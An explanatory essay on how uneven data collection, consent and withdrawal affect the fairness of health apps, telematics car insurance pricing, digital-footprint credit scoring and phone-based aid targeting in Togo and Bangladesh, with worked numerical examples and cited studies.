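In 2012, Boston released Street Bump, an app that used a phone's accelerometer to detect the jolt of a pothole and its GPS to report the location. In *The Hidden Biases in Big Data*, Kate Crawford (2013) pointed out that the app would find potholes mainly where smartphone owners drove. Poorer people were less likely to own a smartphone, and among older residents ownership could be as low as 16%. The reports alone would not reveal the problem, because a street that no app user drives on produces no reports, just like a street without potholes. The city addressed this by first giving the app to its road inspectors, who cover every neighbourhood.

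Researchers can measure such gaps with outside records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials used location data from phone apps to see where people gathered, but the data did not include age or race. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Guha and colleagues, 2021) compared the data with North Carolina's voting records, which show who voted at each polling place and give their age and race. The phone data was less likely to capture older and non-white voters.

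The effect on public services can be large. Suppose 1,000 people visit each of two places, but the data captures 10% of visitors to the first and 5% of visitors to the second. The data would show 100 visits to the first and 50 to the second, so an agency that distributed virus tests by recorded visits would give the second place half as many tests. Coston and colleagues warn that this could harm older people and minorities, who were also at higher risk from the virus.

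Smartphones are more common now, but just over two-thirds of American adults don't use a wearable. My Heart Counts, a Stanford study that began in 2015, shows how uneven the resulting data can be. Participants joined through an iPhone app and used their own devices. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis et al., 2023) analysed data from about 50,000 of them, of whom roughly one in ten shared basic activity data. Men outnumbered women five to one. About 46% of the men had some data from a watch, compared with 28% of the women, and the women also tended to have older and cheaper phones. By contrast, non-white participants were more likely than white ones to have watch data (41% compared with 36%).

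The researchers also trained models to predict the next day's steps, which an app could use to set goals. People with diabetes in the data walked less on average, and a model adapted to this group gave all of them low goals, even those who were active. Tailoring a model to a small group can therefore replace the overall average with the group's average, which may also fit individuals poorly.

My Heart Counts was still not representative after ten more years of recruitment. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) released data that the study collected up to December 2025. The participants were 77.1% male and 82.4% white. About half contributed less than a week of data, and only about 30% contributed more than a month. A method that needs a month of heart rates, such as Apple's age estimate, would be unusable for most of them.

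The people most likely to join a study are not always the most likely to stay in it. *Indicators of Retention in Remote Digital Health Studies* (Pratap, Neto and colleagues, 2020) combined data from eight US app studies with more than 100,000 participants. Half of the participants dropped out within 5.5 days. Older people and people with the illness under study tended to stay longer, so dropout may partly offset the initial shortage of older participants.

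### People who refuse

Suppose an app estimates how long people sleep from how little they move. In this invented example, among people with the same movement pattern, those in group A sleep 7 hours on average and those in group B sleep 6, because people in B lie awake without moving for longer. The app doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it predicts the average sleep of everyone in its training data with that pattern. If the data includes 500 such people from each group, it predicts 6.5 hours, which is half an hour too low on average for group A and half an hour too high for group B.

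Now suppose 10% of group A and 60% of group B opt out, at random within each group. The data then contains 450 people from A and 200 from B, and the prediction becomes

(450 × 7 + 200 × 6) / 650 ≈ 6.69 hours.

The error in the average rises to 0.69 hours for B and falls to 0.31 for A. Members of B who opt out of training but still use the app get the worse estimates, and so do the 200 members who shared their data.

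The result is worse if the people who refuse differ from those who share. Suppose the 300 refusers in B sleep 5.5 hours on average and the 200 sharers sleep 6.75, so the group's average is still 6. The prediction rises to 6.92 hours, which is 0.92 hours above B's average. But the company can check its model only against the sharers, so it measures an error of only 0.17 hours. The same problem can affect insurers when drivers refuse monitoring.

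Health researchers call it consent bias when patients who agree to the use of their records differ from those who do not. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked 161,604 patients for this permission. About two-thirds agreed. They often differed from those who did not, but the differences varied in size and direction between studies, so it is hard to predict who will be missing.

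The way researchers ask for consent greatly affects how many people share their data. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data* (De Man et al., 2023) includes one study that compared the two procedures directly. In that study, 21% of people took part when they had to opt in, and 95.6% did when they were included unless they opted out. Across the opt-in studies, participants were more likely to be male, educated and well off. Asking people to opt in gives them more control over their data, but probably makes the data less representative.

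Participants in My Heart Counts could limit their data to Stanford or allow qualified researchers worldwide to use it. Schuetz and colleagues had permission to release data from 11,894 of 16,993 users, or 70%. Those users supplied about 84% of the recorded hours, which suggests that people who were more wary of sharing also contributed less data on average.

### People who withdraw after training

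People may also change their minds after a company has trained a model on their data. EU law gives them a right to erasure in many circumstances, but deleting a record does not remove what the model learned from it. Machine unlearning aims to produce the model that the company would have had without that record. The most reliable way is to retrain from scratch, which can take a lot of computation. SISA, a method that needs less, divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. When someone withdraws, the company retrains only the model that used their record.

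Even perfect unlearning can make a model less fair. If 60% of group B and 10% of group A withdrew from the sleep app, retraining without their data would give the same errors as if those people had refused to share it from the start.

*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared SISA with full retraining and an approximate method on three standard datasets. Deletions spread evenly across the data did not necessarily affect fairness, but when deletions were uneven, SISA gave fairer results than the other methods. *No Matter How You Slice It* (Koch and Soll, 2023) found that SISA is less accurate on rare classes, because dividing the data leaves each model few examples of them. The two findings are compatible because these classes are outcomes to predict, not groups of people. SISA might still work badly for a rare illness in a small group.

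Fairness corrections also complicate unlearning. In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain that standard methods assume each record contributes separately to the training objective, while a fairness constraint may compare records from different groups. Removing one person's record then changes how many others contribute. Their method handles such comparisons and, in their experiments, preserved fairness better than standard unlearning when people withdrew.

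### Who should provide the missing data?

Collecting more data from under-represented groups is an obvious remedy, but it makes them give up more privacy than everyone else. Suppose a town has 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. A developer who wants data from 900 people in each group needs 10% of group A but 90% of group B. If most of group B refuses, the developer can get as much data from each group only by recording those who agree for longer or in more detail.

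Recruiters may also look for people who can't easily refuse. In 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google's Pixel 4 phone had targeted people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them five-dollar gift cards. Some participants said the contractors had misled them about what they were doing. Google said it wanted a diverse dataset so that the phone would work fairly for everyone, and suspended the collection.

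Giving the existing data more weight avoids the need to collect more. In the sleep example, counting each sharer in B 2.25 times brings the prediction back to 6.5 hours if people opted out at random, but it does not correct for refusers who sleep less than sharers. It also makes the model depend more on each of the 200 people who shared, which can increase the exposure that Ferry and colleagues describe for members of small groups. Adding noise to hide these people may make predictions for the group less accurate.

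The privacy objection is weakest when the problem is the sensor. Under the FDA's draft, an oximeter study needs about 40 volunteers in each skin-tone group, and a better device then helps people who never shared any data. When data is missing because some people don't own the devices, filling the gap may require many more participants, but a developer can lend them devices and pay them for a limited study. The objection is strongest when people have already refused to share their data. A company can offer them better terms and ask again, but if it makes sharing a condition of using the service, they no longer have much choice.

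## Does tracking drivers make car insurance fairer?

People may be more willing to share their data if the alternative is that a company judges them by their age or sex. In car insurance, a careful 19-year-old usually pays for the crashes of other 19-year-olds. Telematics could let her insurer charge her for her own driving, which makes car insurance the clearest case where more surveillance might make companies rely less on group membership. But the same data can help an insurer guess which groups a driver belongs to, and people who refuse tracking may pay more.

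### What insurers record

Insurers collect driving data through a device that plugs into the car, equipment the carmaker installed, or a phone app. Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, list variables based on a large Canadian insurer's records. These variables include the miles driven, the share of driving on each day of the week and in rush hours, the share of long trips, and the number of sudden accelerations, hard brakes and fast turns per 1,000 miles.

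To set a premium, the insurer estimates how many claims a driver will make and what they will cost. A driver expected to make 0.1 claims a year at $6,000 each has an expected annual loss of $600. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, report that US insurers turn such estimates into prices by multiplying a base rate by factors for the driver, vehicle, location, past record and level of cover, then adding overheads and profit.

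Telematics usually adds one more factor to those insurers already use to set premiums. In the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied, new customers could plug in a device for up to six months. The insurer combined their mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking into one score, which then changed their premium at every renewal. The average change was a discount of about 7%, but a bad score could raise the price.

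### Why deleting sex fails

In 1985, Montana became the first US state to ban insurers from using sex to set prices. Several other states followed, and an EU ban took effect in 2012. The simplest way to comply is to delete sex from the pricing model, but Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) explain in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* why this doesn't remove the influence of sex on prices.

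Let X be everything the insurer may use and d a person's protected trait. Write μ(X, d) for the expected loss of someone with data X and trait d. A model without the trait can only estimate the average loss of everyone who shares the same X. That average is

μ(X) = Σ μ(X, d) × P(d | X),

where the sum runs over all values of d. The problem is P(d | X), the probability that someone with data X has trait d. The model never calculates this probability, but it learns from past customers, and those with a given X include each group in exactly these proportions.

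Suppose members of group A have an expected loss of $500 and members of group B $700, whatever time of day they drive. The only other variable is night driving. Group B makes up 80% of night drivers and 20% of day drivers. The model without the trait then charges

- night drivers 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 700 = $660
- day drivers 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 700 = $540.

Customers who drive at night pay $120 extra, even though night driving causes no losses. If half of all customers drive at night, group B pays $636 on average and group A pays $564, so $72 of the original $200 gap remains. The ban also raises the price for a member of group A who works nights from $500 to $660.

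More data makes this worse if it helps reveal the trait. If X revealed it perfectly, prices would return to $500 and $700 and the ban would have no effect. Telematics gives an insurer dozens of new variables, so it could restore much of the gap a ban was meant to close.

Some evidence suggests that insurers began basing prices on other variables after the European ban. Boucher and Pigeon write that insurers there now rely on factors more directly linked to driving, such as mileage and the brand of the car. The formula predicts such a shift, but that doesn't mean the new factors are mostly proxies for sex. Mileage affects how often people crash, whereas a car's brand may reveal more about who buys it. To find out how much the new factors reflect driving and how much they serve as proxies for sex, researchers would have to compare what men and women with the same driving habits paid before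 and after the ban.

### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm and colleagues propose replacing P(d | X) with weights that are the same for everyone:

μ*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d).

They call the result the discrimination-free price. The natural weights are each group's share of all customers. If the two groups are the same size, the price in the example is 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 700 = $600 for both night and day drivers.

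A surcharge remains if the behaviour itself raises losses. Suppose night driving adds $40 to the expected loss in both groups. The table compares the two methods.

| | Day driver | Night driver | Night surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night driving adds nothing, trait deleted | $540 | $660 | $120 |
| Night driving adds nothing, discrimination-free | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| Night driving adds $40, trait deleted | $540 | $700 | $160 |
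| Night driving adds $40, discrimination-free | $600 | $640 | $40 |

To estimate μ(X, d), the insurer must know the protected trait of at least some customers, so it has to collect the information it is trying not to use. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs the trait for only some customers, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the case where the insurer has only a noisy version of the trait.

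The discrimination-free price also doesn't guarantee demographic parity. When night driving adds $40, group B still pays $632 on average and group A $608, because more of group B drives at night. Lindholm and colleagues say their definition covers only the inference of the trait, not broader ideas of fairness. Some actuaries would object that members of group A now pay $100 more than their expected loss, which is the traditional actuarial standard for a fair premium.

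The premiums may also fail to cover the claims. Suppose night driving adds $100 for members of group B and nothing for group A. The average loss is then $640, but the discrimination-free prices of $600 and $650 bring in only $625 per customer. The insurer can close this gap by changing the weights to 44% for group A and 56% for group B.

### Can driving data replace age and sex?

The discrimination-free price changes how the insurer calculates prices from the data it already has. Telematics might make that change unnecessary by measuring whatever causes the groups to differ. Suppose the $200 gap exists only because group B drives more. High-mileage drivers cost $800 and low-mileage drivers $400 in both groups, but 75% of group B and 25% of group A have high mileage. Once the insurer records mileage, knowing a driver's group no longer helps it predict costs. A low-mileage member of group B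 pays $400 instead of $700. Group B still pays more on average, but only because its members drive more.

Boucher and Pigeon tested whether driving data works this way for five sensitive variables: age, sex, marital status, credit score and territory. They used 100,000 synthetic policies modeled on the Canadian insurer's customers, then checked the results on the insurer's real data. After fitting a model with telematics, they tested whether its errors still varied with each sensitive variable. If they did not, the variable added no predictive information beyond what the model already used.

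The most impressive result was for age, which had been one of the strongest predictors of claims but lost nearly all its value in the synthetic data once the model included telematics. Boucher and Pigeon also report that telematics made sex and marital status less necessary, but these had little effect to begin with. They had dropped sex from their basic pricing model before adding any driving data, so the study provides little evidence that telematics can replace sex where sex does help predict claims.

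The results for territory and credit score were less encouraging. In the synthetic data, territory lost most of its influence and credit score lost some. In the real data, both reductions were much smaller. Critics most often suspect these two variables of being proxies for race, but the data did not include race, so the study could not test that directly.

The results on real data deserve more weight. On the synthetic policies, XGBoost, a flexible machine-learning method, predicted the number of claims with a squared error about 27% lower than a simpler regression's. On the insurer's real records, the improvement was just over 1%. Boucher and Pigeon could not explain the difference. The process that generated the synthetic data may have introduced patterns that real drivers don't show but a flexible model can exploit.

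Even the result for age has two possible explanations. Driving data may capture the habits that make young people crash more often, as mileage does in the example above. Or the model may infer drivers' ages from the data and set prices accordingly. Boucher and Pigeon's test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because adding age would not improve the predictions if the data already contained a perfect proxy for it. They also suggest using telematics "to derive the same information" as age and marital status, which would be proxy discrimination by Lindholm and colleagues' definition.

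Hard braking and acceleration were only weakly correlated with the sensitive variables, so they are unlikely to be strong proxies by themselves. Patterns of vehicle use were more clearly correlated with age. An insurer could test whether distance driven is merely a proxy for age by comparing drivers within age groups. If people who drive further make more claims among both 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds, distance predicts claims independently of age.

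### Night shifts and city traffic

Night driving and hard braking depend partly on people's jobs and addresses. A nurse who works nights has to drive home when her shift ends, and someone who drives in city traffic has to brake hard more often. Neither can easily avoid a surcharge for these habits by driving more carefully.

There is good evidence that hard braking predicts claims. Boucher and Pigeon found that the number of claims rose clearly with the number of hard brakes per day. But the daily count also rises with distance driven. If two people each brake hard 5 times per 1,000 miles, the one who drives 50 miles a day has five times the daily count of the one who drives 10. So part of the link between hard braking and claims may come from mileage.

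City driving carries more risk per mile than highway driving, so a surcharge on city residents may be partly justified. But an insurer that already charges more for an urban address has to recalculate that charge when it starts multiplying the premium by a braking factor. Otherwise, city residents will pay twice for some of the risk of city traffic.

The evidence on night driving is weaker. Boucher and Pigeon list rush-hour driving among their variables but not night driving, and they found no clear link between rush-hour driving and claims. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied did penalise night driving, and its score predicted claims well. Drivers in the best fifth of scores later made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while those in the worst fifth made 40% more. But these figures are for the whole score, so they don't show how much night driving contributed, or whether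 shift workers who drive at night are as risky as people returning from bars.

Evidence by race is also scarce. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data*, a 2024 Consumer Reports survey found median savings of $120 a year from telematics, with higher savings for Black and Latino drivers than for white and Asian drivers. This is only modest evidence against the fear that tracking is especially costly for minorities, because the people surveyed had chosen to take part, and a group that starts with higher premiums saves more dollars from the same percentage discount.

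Becca Cramer, speaking for the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, cited the same survey and argued that telematics scores use factors that correlate strongly with race and income. Both points could be right. Even if night driving correlates with race, using it could still be an improvement if it replaces a credit score that correlates with race more strongly. But if the insurer uses both scores, minorities may be disadvantaged by both.

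### General Motors' Smart Driver

Those insurers' customers had agreed to the tracking, but according to regulators, General Motors' customers had not agreed to let insurers have their data. From 2016 to 2024, GM ran Smart Driver, a programme it presented as a way for people to improve their driving. It enrolled millions of drivers, many of whom also used OnStar, GM's safety, navigation and diagnostic service.

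State attorneys general alleged that GM sold drivers' data without permission after promising not to, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). Data brokers bought records of how and where people drove and resold them to insurers, which used the records to set rates, sometimes raising them.

Regulators acted in three steps:

- In January 2025, GM agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, not to give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.
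- In May 2026, it agreed to pay $12.75 million to settle a California investigation into alleged sales to two data brokers.
- On October 29, 2026, it announced a $220 million settlement with the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia. GM must also limit the driving data it collects and get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing it.

Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general and a leader of the coalition, said people had "bought a car, not a tracking device." GM said the settlement reinforces steps it had already taken to strengthen privacy.

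Drivers who don't know about a score have no reason to drive more safely to improve it, so secret tracking lacks one of the main benefits insurers claim for telematics.

The settlement doesn't stop other companies from selling such data where the law allows it. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports that California's governor vetoed a ban on selling location and other sensitive data in September 2026, calling the ban "a step too far".

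### When refusing becomes a signal

Asking for consent protects people only if they can afford to refuse. Suppose four drivers have expected losses of $300, $500, $700 and $900. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $600. It then offers to charge drivers their own expected loss if they agree to be tracked.

The $300 and $500 drivers accept tracking. The other two cost $800 on average, so the insurer raises the price for untracked drivers to $800. The $700 driver can now save $100 by accepting, which leaves only the $900 driver untracked. Economists call this unravelling. By then, refusing is a sign of high risk, and a safe driver who refused to protect their privacy would pay as much as the worst driver.

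Unravelling can stop early if people dislike being tracked. Suppose each driver would pay $150 to avoid it. The $300 driver still accepts tracking, because she saves $300. The remaining three then cost $700 on average, so the $500 driver would save $200 and accepts too. The price for the last two rises to $800, but the $700 driver would save only $100, so he refuses and the process stops.

Jin and Vasserman followed more than a million customers of a large US insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, a period that includes the launch of its voluntary tracking programme. Only 10 to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring, and unravelling did not occur in practice. Before any monitoring discount, people who refused paid the same price as those who agreed.

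One reason was that people disliked being monitored. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer found it as unpleasant as losing $93. That estimate includes the effort of driving more carefully and of deciding whether to join, as well as the loss of privacy. Competition also protected drivers who refused. If the insurer had charged them more, they could have moved to rivals, most of which did not yet track anyone.

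The small number of tracked drivers also gives the insurer little reason to charge everyone else more. Drivers who completed monitoring made 22% fewer claims afterward than unmonitored drivers. If 15% of customers complete monitoring, the rest cost the insurer only about 3% more than the overall average. If 60% completed it and the difference in claims stayed the same, the rest would cost about 15% more.

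The study doesn't rule out unravelling today. In the three states that Jin and Vasserman used to model customers' choices, the insurer they studied was the only one offering monitoring until the second half of 2016. By 2017, insurers serving over 60% of the US market offered it. If every insurer tracks drivers, people who refuse have fewer alternatives.

Some tracking programmes attract safer drivers, while others attract riskier ones. In Jin and Vasserman's American data, drivers who joined were safer than others with similar characteristics, even after accounting for the effect of being watched. Boucher and Pigeon found that 10 to 15% of customers at the Canadian insurer chose telematics, and an unusually high share of them were risky. The Canadian programme offered discounts of up to 25%, which appealed to young drivers with expensive policies. The American programme could also raise prices,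 which probably discouraged people who expected a bad score. Refusing to join is a much less reliable sign of high risk when a programme attracts risky drivers.

Monitoring also changed how people drove. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored customers to account for other changes over time. They estimate that people were about 30% safer while monitored. Claims rose when monitoring ended, so the gain may last only as long as the monitoring does. Drivers who didn't join might also have improved less if they had been monitored.

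In Jin and Vasserman's model, letting drivers take their scores to a competing insurer would leave consumers worse off. The insurer pays for the initial discounts with profits it later makes from information that rivals lack, so it would offer less monitoring if it had to share that information. Less monitoring might be welcome for privacy, although Jin and Vasserman's estimate already counts people's dislike of being tracked.

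### California's Assembly Bill 311

California is the only US state that doesn't let insurers use telematics to set car insurance rates. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, rates must depend mainly on a driver's safety record, miles driven and years of experience. Drivers with a good record get a 20% discount. Assembly Bill 311, by Assemblymember Tina McKinnor, would have let drivers choose to have telematics count towards their driving record.

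The bill included several privacy protections. According to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026), insurers would have needed written consent and could not have forced drivers to take part or penalised them for refusing. They could not have collected biometric data, audio, video or unrelated location data. Insurers could have used the driving data only to price car insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

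Road-safety groups and insurers supported the bill, mainly because they expected tracking to save lives. Parents and friends of people killed in crashes spoke for it at a hearing. Damian Kevitt, a cyclist who lost a leg when a car hit him, cited two studies in which drivers behaved better when they could earn money for it. The insurance industry had backed both studies, but Jin and Vasserman's finding also supports the argument, at least while the tracking lasts.

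The state's insurance department opposed the bill, concerned that insurers could avoid responsibility for privacy violations by the outside companies that process driving data. It also pointed to figures from Maryland, where in 2023 telematics lowered premiums for 31% of enrolled drivers, raised them for 24% and made no difference for 45%. Drivers therefore can't count on a discount, but the figures don't show whether prices became less fair, because accurate pricing would also raise premiums for some people.

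The Consumer Federation of America sees some promise in telematics, but its *Oppose AB 311* (2026) objects that the bill would have let insurers keep their models confidential and would not have required them to test whether the models disadvantage protected groups. It also warns that, after the first policy term, people who had never caused a crash or got a ticket could lose the 20% discount because of a low score, which would raise their premium by a quarter.

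Privacy advocates argued that consent means little when state law requires drivers to buy insurance. The bill's ban on penalties might not have solved this, because a discount for some customers can work like a penalty for others. If an insurer raises its base rate from $900 to $1,000 and gives tracked drivers 10% off, they still pay $900, while drivers who decline tracking pay $100 more than before. A regulator would have to monitor the base rate as well as the discount.

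The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, ending its chances for the year. The reason is not entirely clear. Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026) quotes Kevitt, whose organisation sponsored the bill, as saying he did not know what had happened. Senator Roger Niello thought the cost was probably to blame. The insurance department had estimated it would need 14 more staff and $2 million to $4 million a year to carry out the law. Supporters had been negotiating with the department over the summer and planned to address its concerns with amendments on the Senate floor, but the bill never reached the floor.

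## Do phone records and online posts make credit, aid and moderation fairer?

A driver who declines tracking can usually still buy insurance, but someone with no credit history may be unable to get a loan at any interest rate. Similarly, a government with no record of incomes can't easily tell who most needs aid. Most people in these situations leave some phone records or online traces, which might help them get loans or aid. But platforms also restrict people based on their posts, using software to remove what it classifies as abuse.

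### Credit scores from a visit to a website

A German online furniture shop ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so every order is a small loan. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) analysed 270,399 of its orders from 2015 and 2016. For 94% of them, the shop had a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and payment records. The shop also had what the researchers call a digital footprint, ten variables that almost any website can record. The table shows how often some customers with a bureau score failed to pay.

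| Trace | Lower-risk customers | Higher-risk customers |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop: 0.74% | Mobile phone: 2.14% |
| Operating system | Apple iOS: 1.07% | Android: 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% |
| Time of order | Noon to 6 pm: 0.89% | Midnight to 6 am: 1.97% |
| Typing error in email address | No: 0.88% | Yes: 5.09% |

A formula using only the footprint predicted default with an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.683 for the bureau score. The two had a correlation of only about 0.1, so each added information the other lacked, and combining them raised the AUC to 0.736. The footprint worked almost as well for customers without a bureau score. On orders the researchers had not used to fit the formula, its AUC was 0.683 for these customers and 0.688 for the rest.

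A lender could use such predictions to accept more people without a credit history, or to choose among them more carefully. In the version published in 2020, Berg and colleagues conclude that the footprint affected access to credit and reduced defaults. Before the shop started using the footprint in October 2015, it judged customers without a credit score in a high-risk segment of orders by where they lived. It accepted about 10% of them, and 11.65% of those it accepted defaulted. Afterwards it still accepted about 10%, but only 6.44% of those defaulted. People without a score therefore got no more credit as a group, although different people among them got it. They may still have gained in the long run, because the shop considered the earlier losses unsustainable and would probably have stopped giving them credit otherwise.

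Some of the footprint is a proxy for income. Owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a top-quarter income, and T-Online's customers tend to be affluent. But traces that cost money to change, such as the device and a paid email account, had an AUC of only 0.61 alone. The other traces, including the time of the order and typing errors, reached 0.67. These may still be related to income, since people who work late shifts may also shop late.

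Adding age to the formula hardly changed the effect of the other variables, and the footprint variables correlated only weakly with sex, age and postcode. These findings are reassuring, but a combination of variables can reveal a trait that none of them reveals individually. The study provides no evidence about ethnicity or disability. For example, people with dyslexia might make more typing errors and therefore look like worse borrowers.

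Customers disclose all this just by visiting the site and registering. Berg and colleagues worry that if many lenders use such scores, people will have to watch their online behavior even when they are not applying for a loan.

### Phone records in South America

The furniture shop had already turned away customers whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, so its data can't show whether they would have paid. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) uses less selective data. A phone company in a middle-income South American country wanted to know which prepaid customers would pay a monthly bill. It offered them about $30 of credit a month, whether their credit records were good, bad or missing. Of the 7,068 who accepted, 11% defaulted, meaning they fell more than 15 days behind.

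The researchers computed about 5,500 indicators from these customers' earlier call and text records. The records contained times, durations, contacts and the locations of phone masts, but not what anyone said or wrote. For example, usage that repeats every month may reflect a salary, and calls during working hours may reflect a regular job.

For customers with a credit record, models using the bureau's data had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The phone models reached 0.61 to 0.76, depending on the method. For customers without a record, they reached 0.63 to 0.77. The higher figures probably overstate how well a lender could predict future repayment. When Björkegren and Grissen trained the two standard phone models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the AUCs fell from 0.71 to 0.63 and from 0.76 to 0.60.

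Even the most cautious phone model identified good borrowers whom a bureau can't score. Among customers with credit records, 9.7% of the safer half as ranked by the bureau's score defaulted, compared with 8.3% of the safer half as ranked by the phone score. Among people without a record whose phone scores were as good as those of the safer half, 6.6% defaulted. This is stronger evidence than the German study's that people without a credit history could get more loans. The company had selected people who used their phones more than average, but when the researchers deleted calls to imitate lighter users, the model stayed accurate until spending fell to about $1 a month.

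Phone records are much more intimate than a shop's ten variables. Björkegren and Grissen left out the identities of a customer's contacts because they were hesitant to let people's friends affect their chances of getting a loan. They did use movement between phone masts, and their method can also use the countries a person calls, which could be a proxy for national origin. They suggest that lenders ask for consent and receive only a single risk score. However, an applicant who refuses and has no other record may be unable to get the loan.

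### How Novissi ranked people by poverty

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, which sent cash to people affected by the COVID-19 lockdowns. Participants registered by phone and received mobile money, which works even on basic phones. The government and the charity GiveDirectly later extended the programme to the poorest 100 of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They had enough money for 29% of the people there, but no up-to-date record of who was poor.

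In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) used phone records to decide who should get aid money. They first surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers about their homes and possessions, and used the answers to estimate each person's daily consumption. They then computed up to 1,042 features from each subscriber's phone records. Such records typically include who called whom, when, for how long and through which mast, as well as mobile data use and mobile money transactions (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024). They trained a model to estimate consumption from these features and applied it to all subscribers. People with the lowest estimates had priority.

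The researchers compared this ranking with other methods by asking how many of the poorest 29% of subscribers each would have missed.

| Method in the rural programme | Share of the poorest 29% missed |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
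| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% |

The phone ranking missed 13% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by prefecture and 21% fewer than choosing them by canton. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) gives the improvement in the rural programme as 4–21%, but the 4% comes from a simulated nationwide programme.

The phone ranking was therefore the best method available, but it missed more than half of the poorest subscribers. The true error is uncertain because the survey didn't measure consumption directly. The researchers estimated it from possessions, using a formula that explained only about 48% of the variation in a national sample. In the nationwide simulation, which used measured consumption, the phone ranking missed 50% of the poorest. A formula based on household survey data would have missed only 37%, but Togo had no such survey covering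 everyone.

### Who Novissi left out

Much of the ranking's accuracy came from where people used their phones. Estimates based only on location had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey measure, compared with 0.41 for estimates based on all the features. Since ethnic groups often live in different regions, a ranking like this could favour some of them. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that models trained on the Togolese data performed differently from region to region.

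Aiken and colleagues checked whether the ranking placed some groups too high or too low for their actual consumption, and found only small differences by sex, ethnicity, religion, age and household type. They also compared the share of each group that would receive aid with the share that was poor. No method matched these shares perfectly, and choosing recipients by area produced the largest gaps. Adding personal data therefore probably made the programme fairer than selecting people by where they lived.

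But the audit covered only households whose phone numbers matched the phone records. In rural Togo, 33% of women and 71% of men owned a phone. If these ownership rates also held among the poor, and the ranking identified 47% of poor phone owners of each sex, it would reach about 16% of poor women and 33% of poor men. The real gap was probably smaller, because people could register by putting their own SIM card in someone else's phone. Still, a model can equally treat men and women who own phones while the programme reaches far fewer women.

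Some of this exclusion arose because people needed a phone or SIM card to register and get paid. Choosing recipients by area instead of by phone ranking would therefore have left out many of the same people.

Using phone records affected the privacy of many more people than applied. The records covered 5.83 million subscribers in a country of about 8 million, while roughly 154,000 people registered for the rural programme. The researchers asked survey participants for consent and replaced phone numbers with codes, but they acknowledge that outsiders can often identify some people in such data. The data also needs regular updating, because precision fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. That drop almost cancelled the advantage over choosing recipients by area.

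### Is the phone ranking worth the errors?

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone data identified very poor households in Afghanistan almost as accurately as survey measures of consumption and wealth did. Combining phone and survey data worked better than using either alone.

The newest comparison comes from Bangladesh, where a programme gave about $300 each to 22,000 households. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) measured consumption in about 5,000 households and tested three ways of finding the poorest. A formula using household characteristics and possessions was the most accurate, followed by phone records. Meetings at which residents ranked their neighbours were the least accurate, though they were more likely to select widows and widowers. Residents may have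 considered hardships that consumption doesn't reflect, so their choices were not necessarily worse.

The advantage of phone records is their low cost. If an agency has to visit a million households to give money to a few thousand, the visits may use up much of the budget. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, after accounting for costs and errors. For the other programmes, a better survey would help poor people more and wouldn't require their call records. The Bangladeshi study used phone records only from surveyed households that had consented, so researchers can at least develop such a model without everyone's data.

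### What noise costs an aid agency

Some aid decisions need only totals. After an earthquake, an agency may want to know how many people left each district, and phone mast records can show this. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023) develops a way to publish such counts with differential privacy. The method counts the trips between each pair of areas, adds Laplace noise to every count, rounds the results and replaces anything below 15 with zero.

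They simulated aid decisions after the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan and a 2008 earthquake in Rwanda. With ε = 0.5, the noisy data was 90–100% accurate in identifying the three areas with the most out-migration. It underestimated the total number of trips out of the affected area by 2.5–8.3%, because many small counts became zero.

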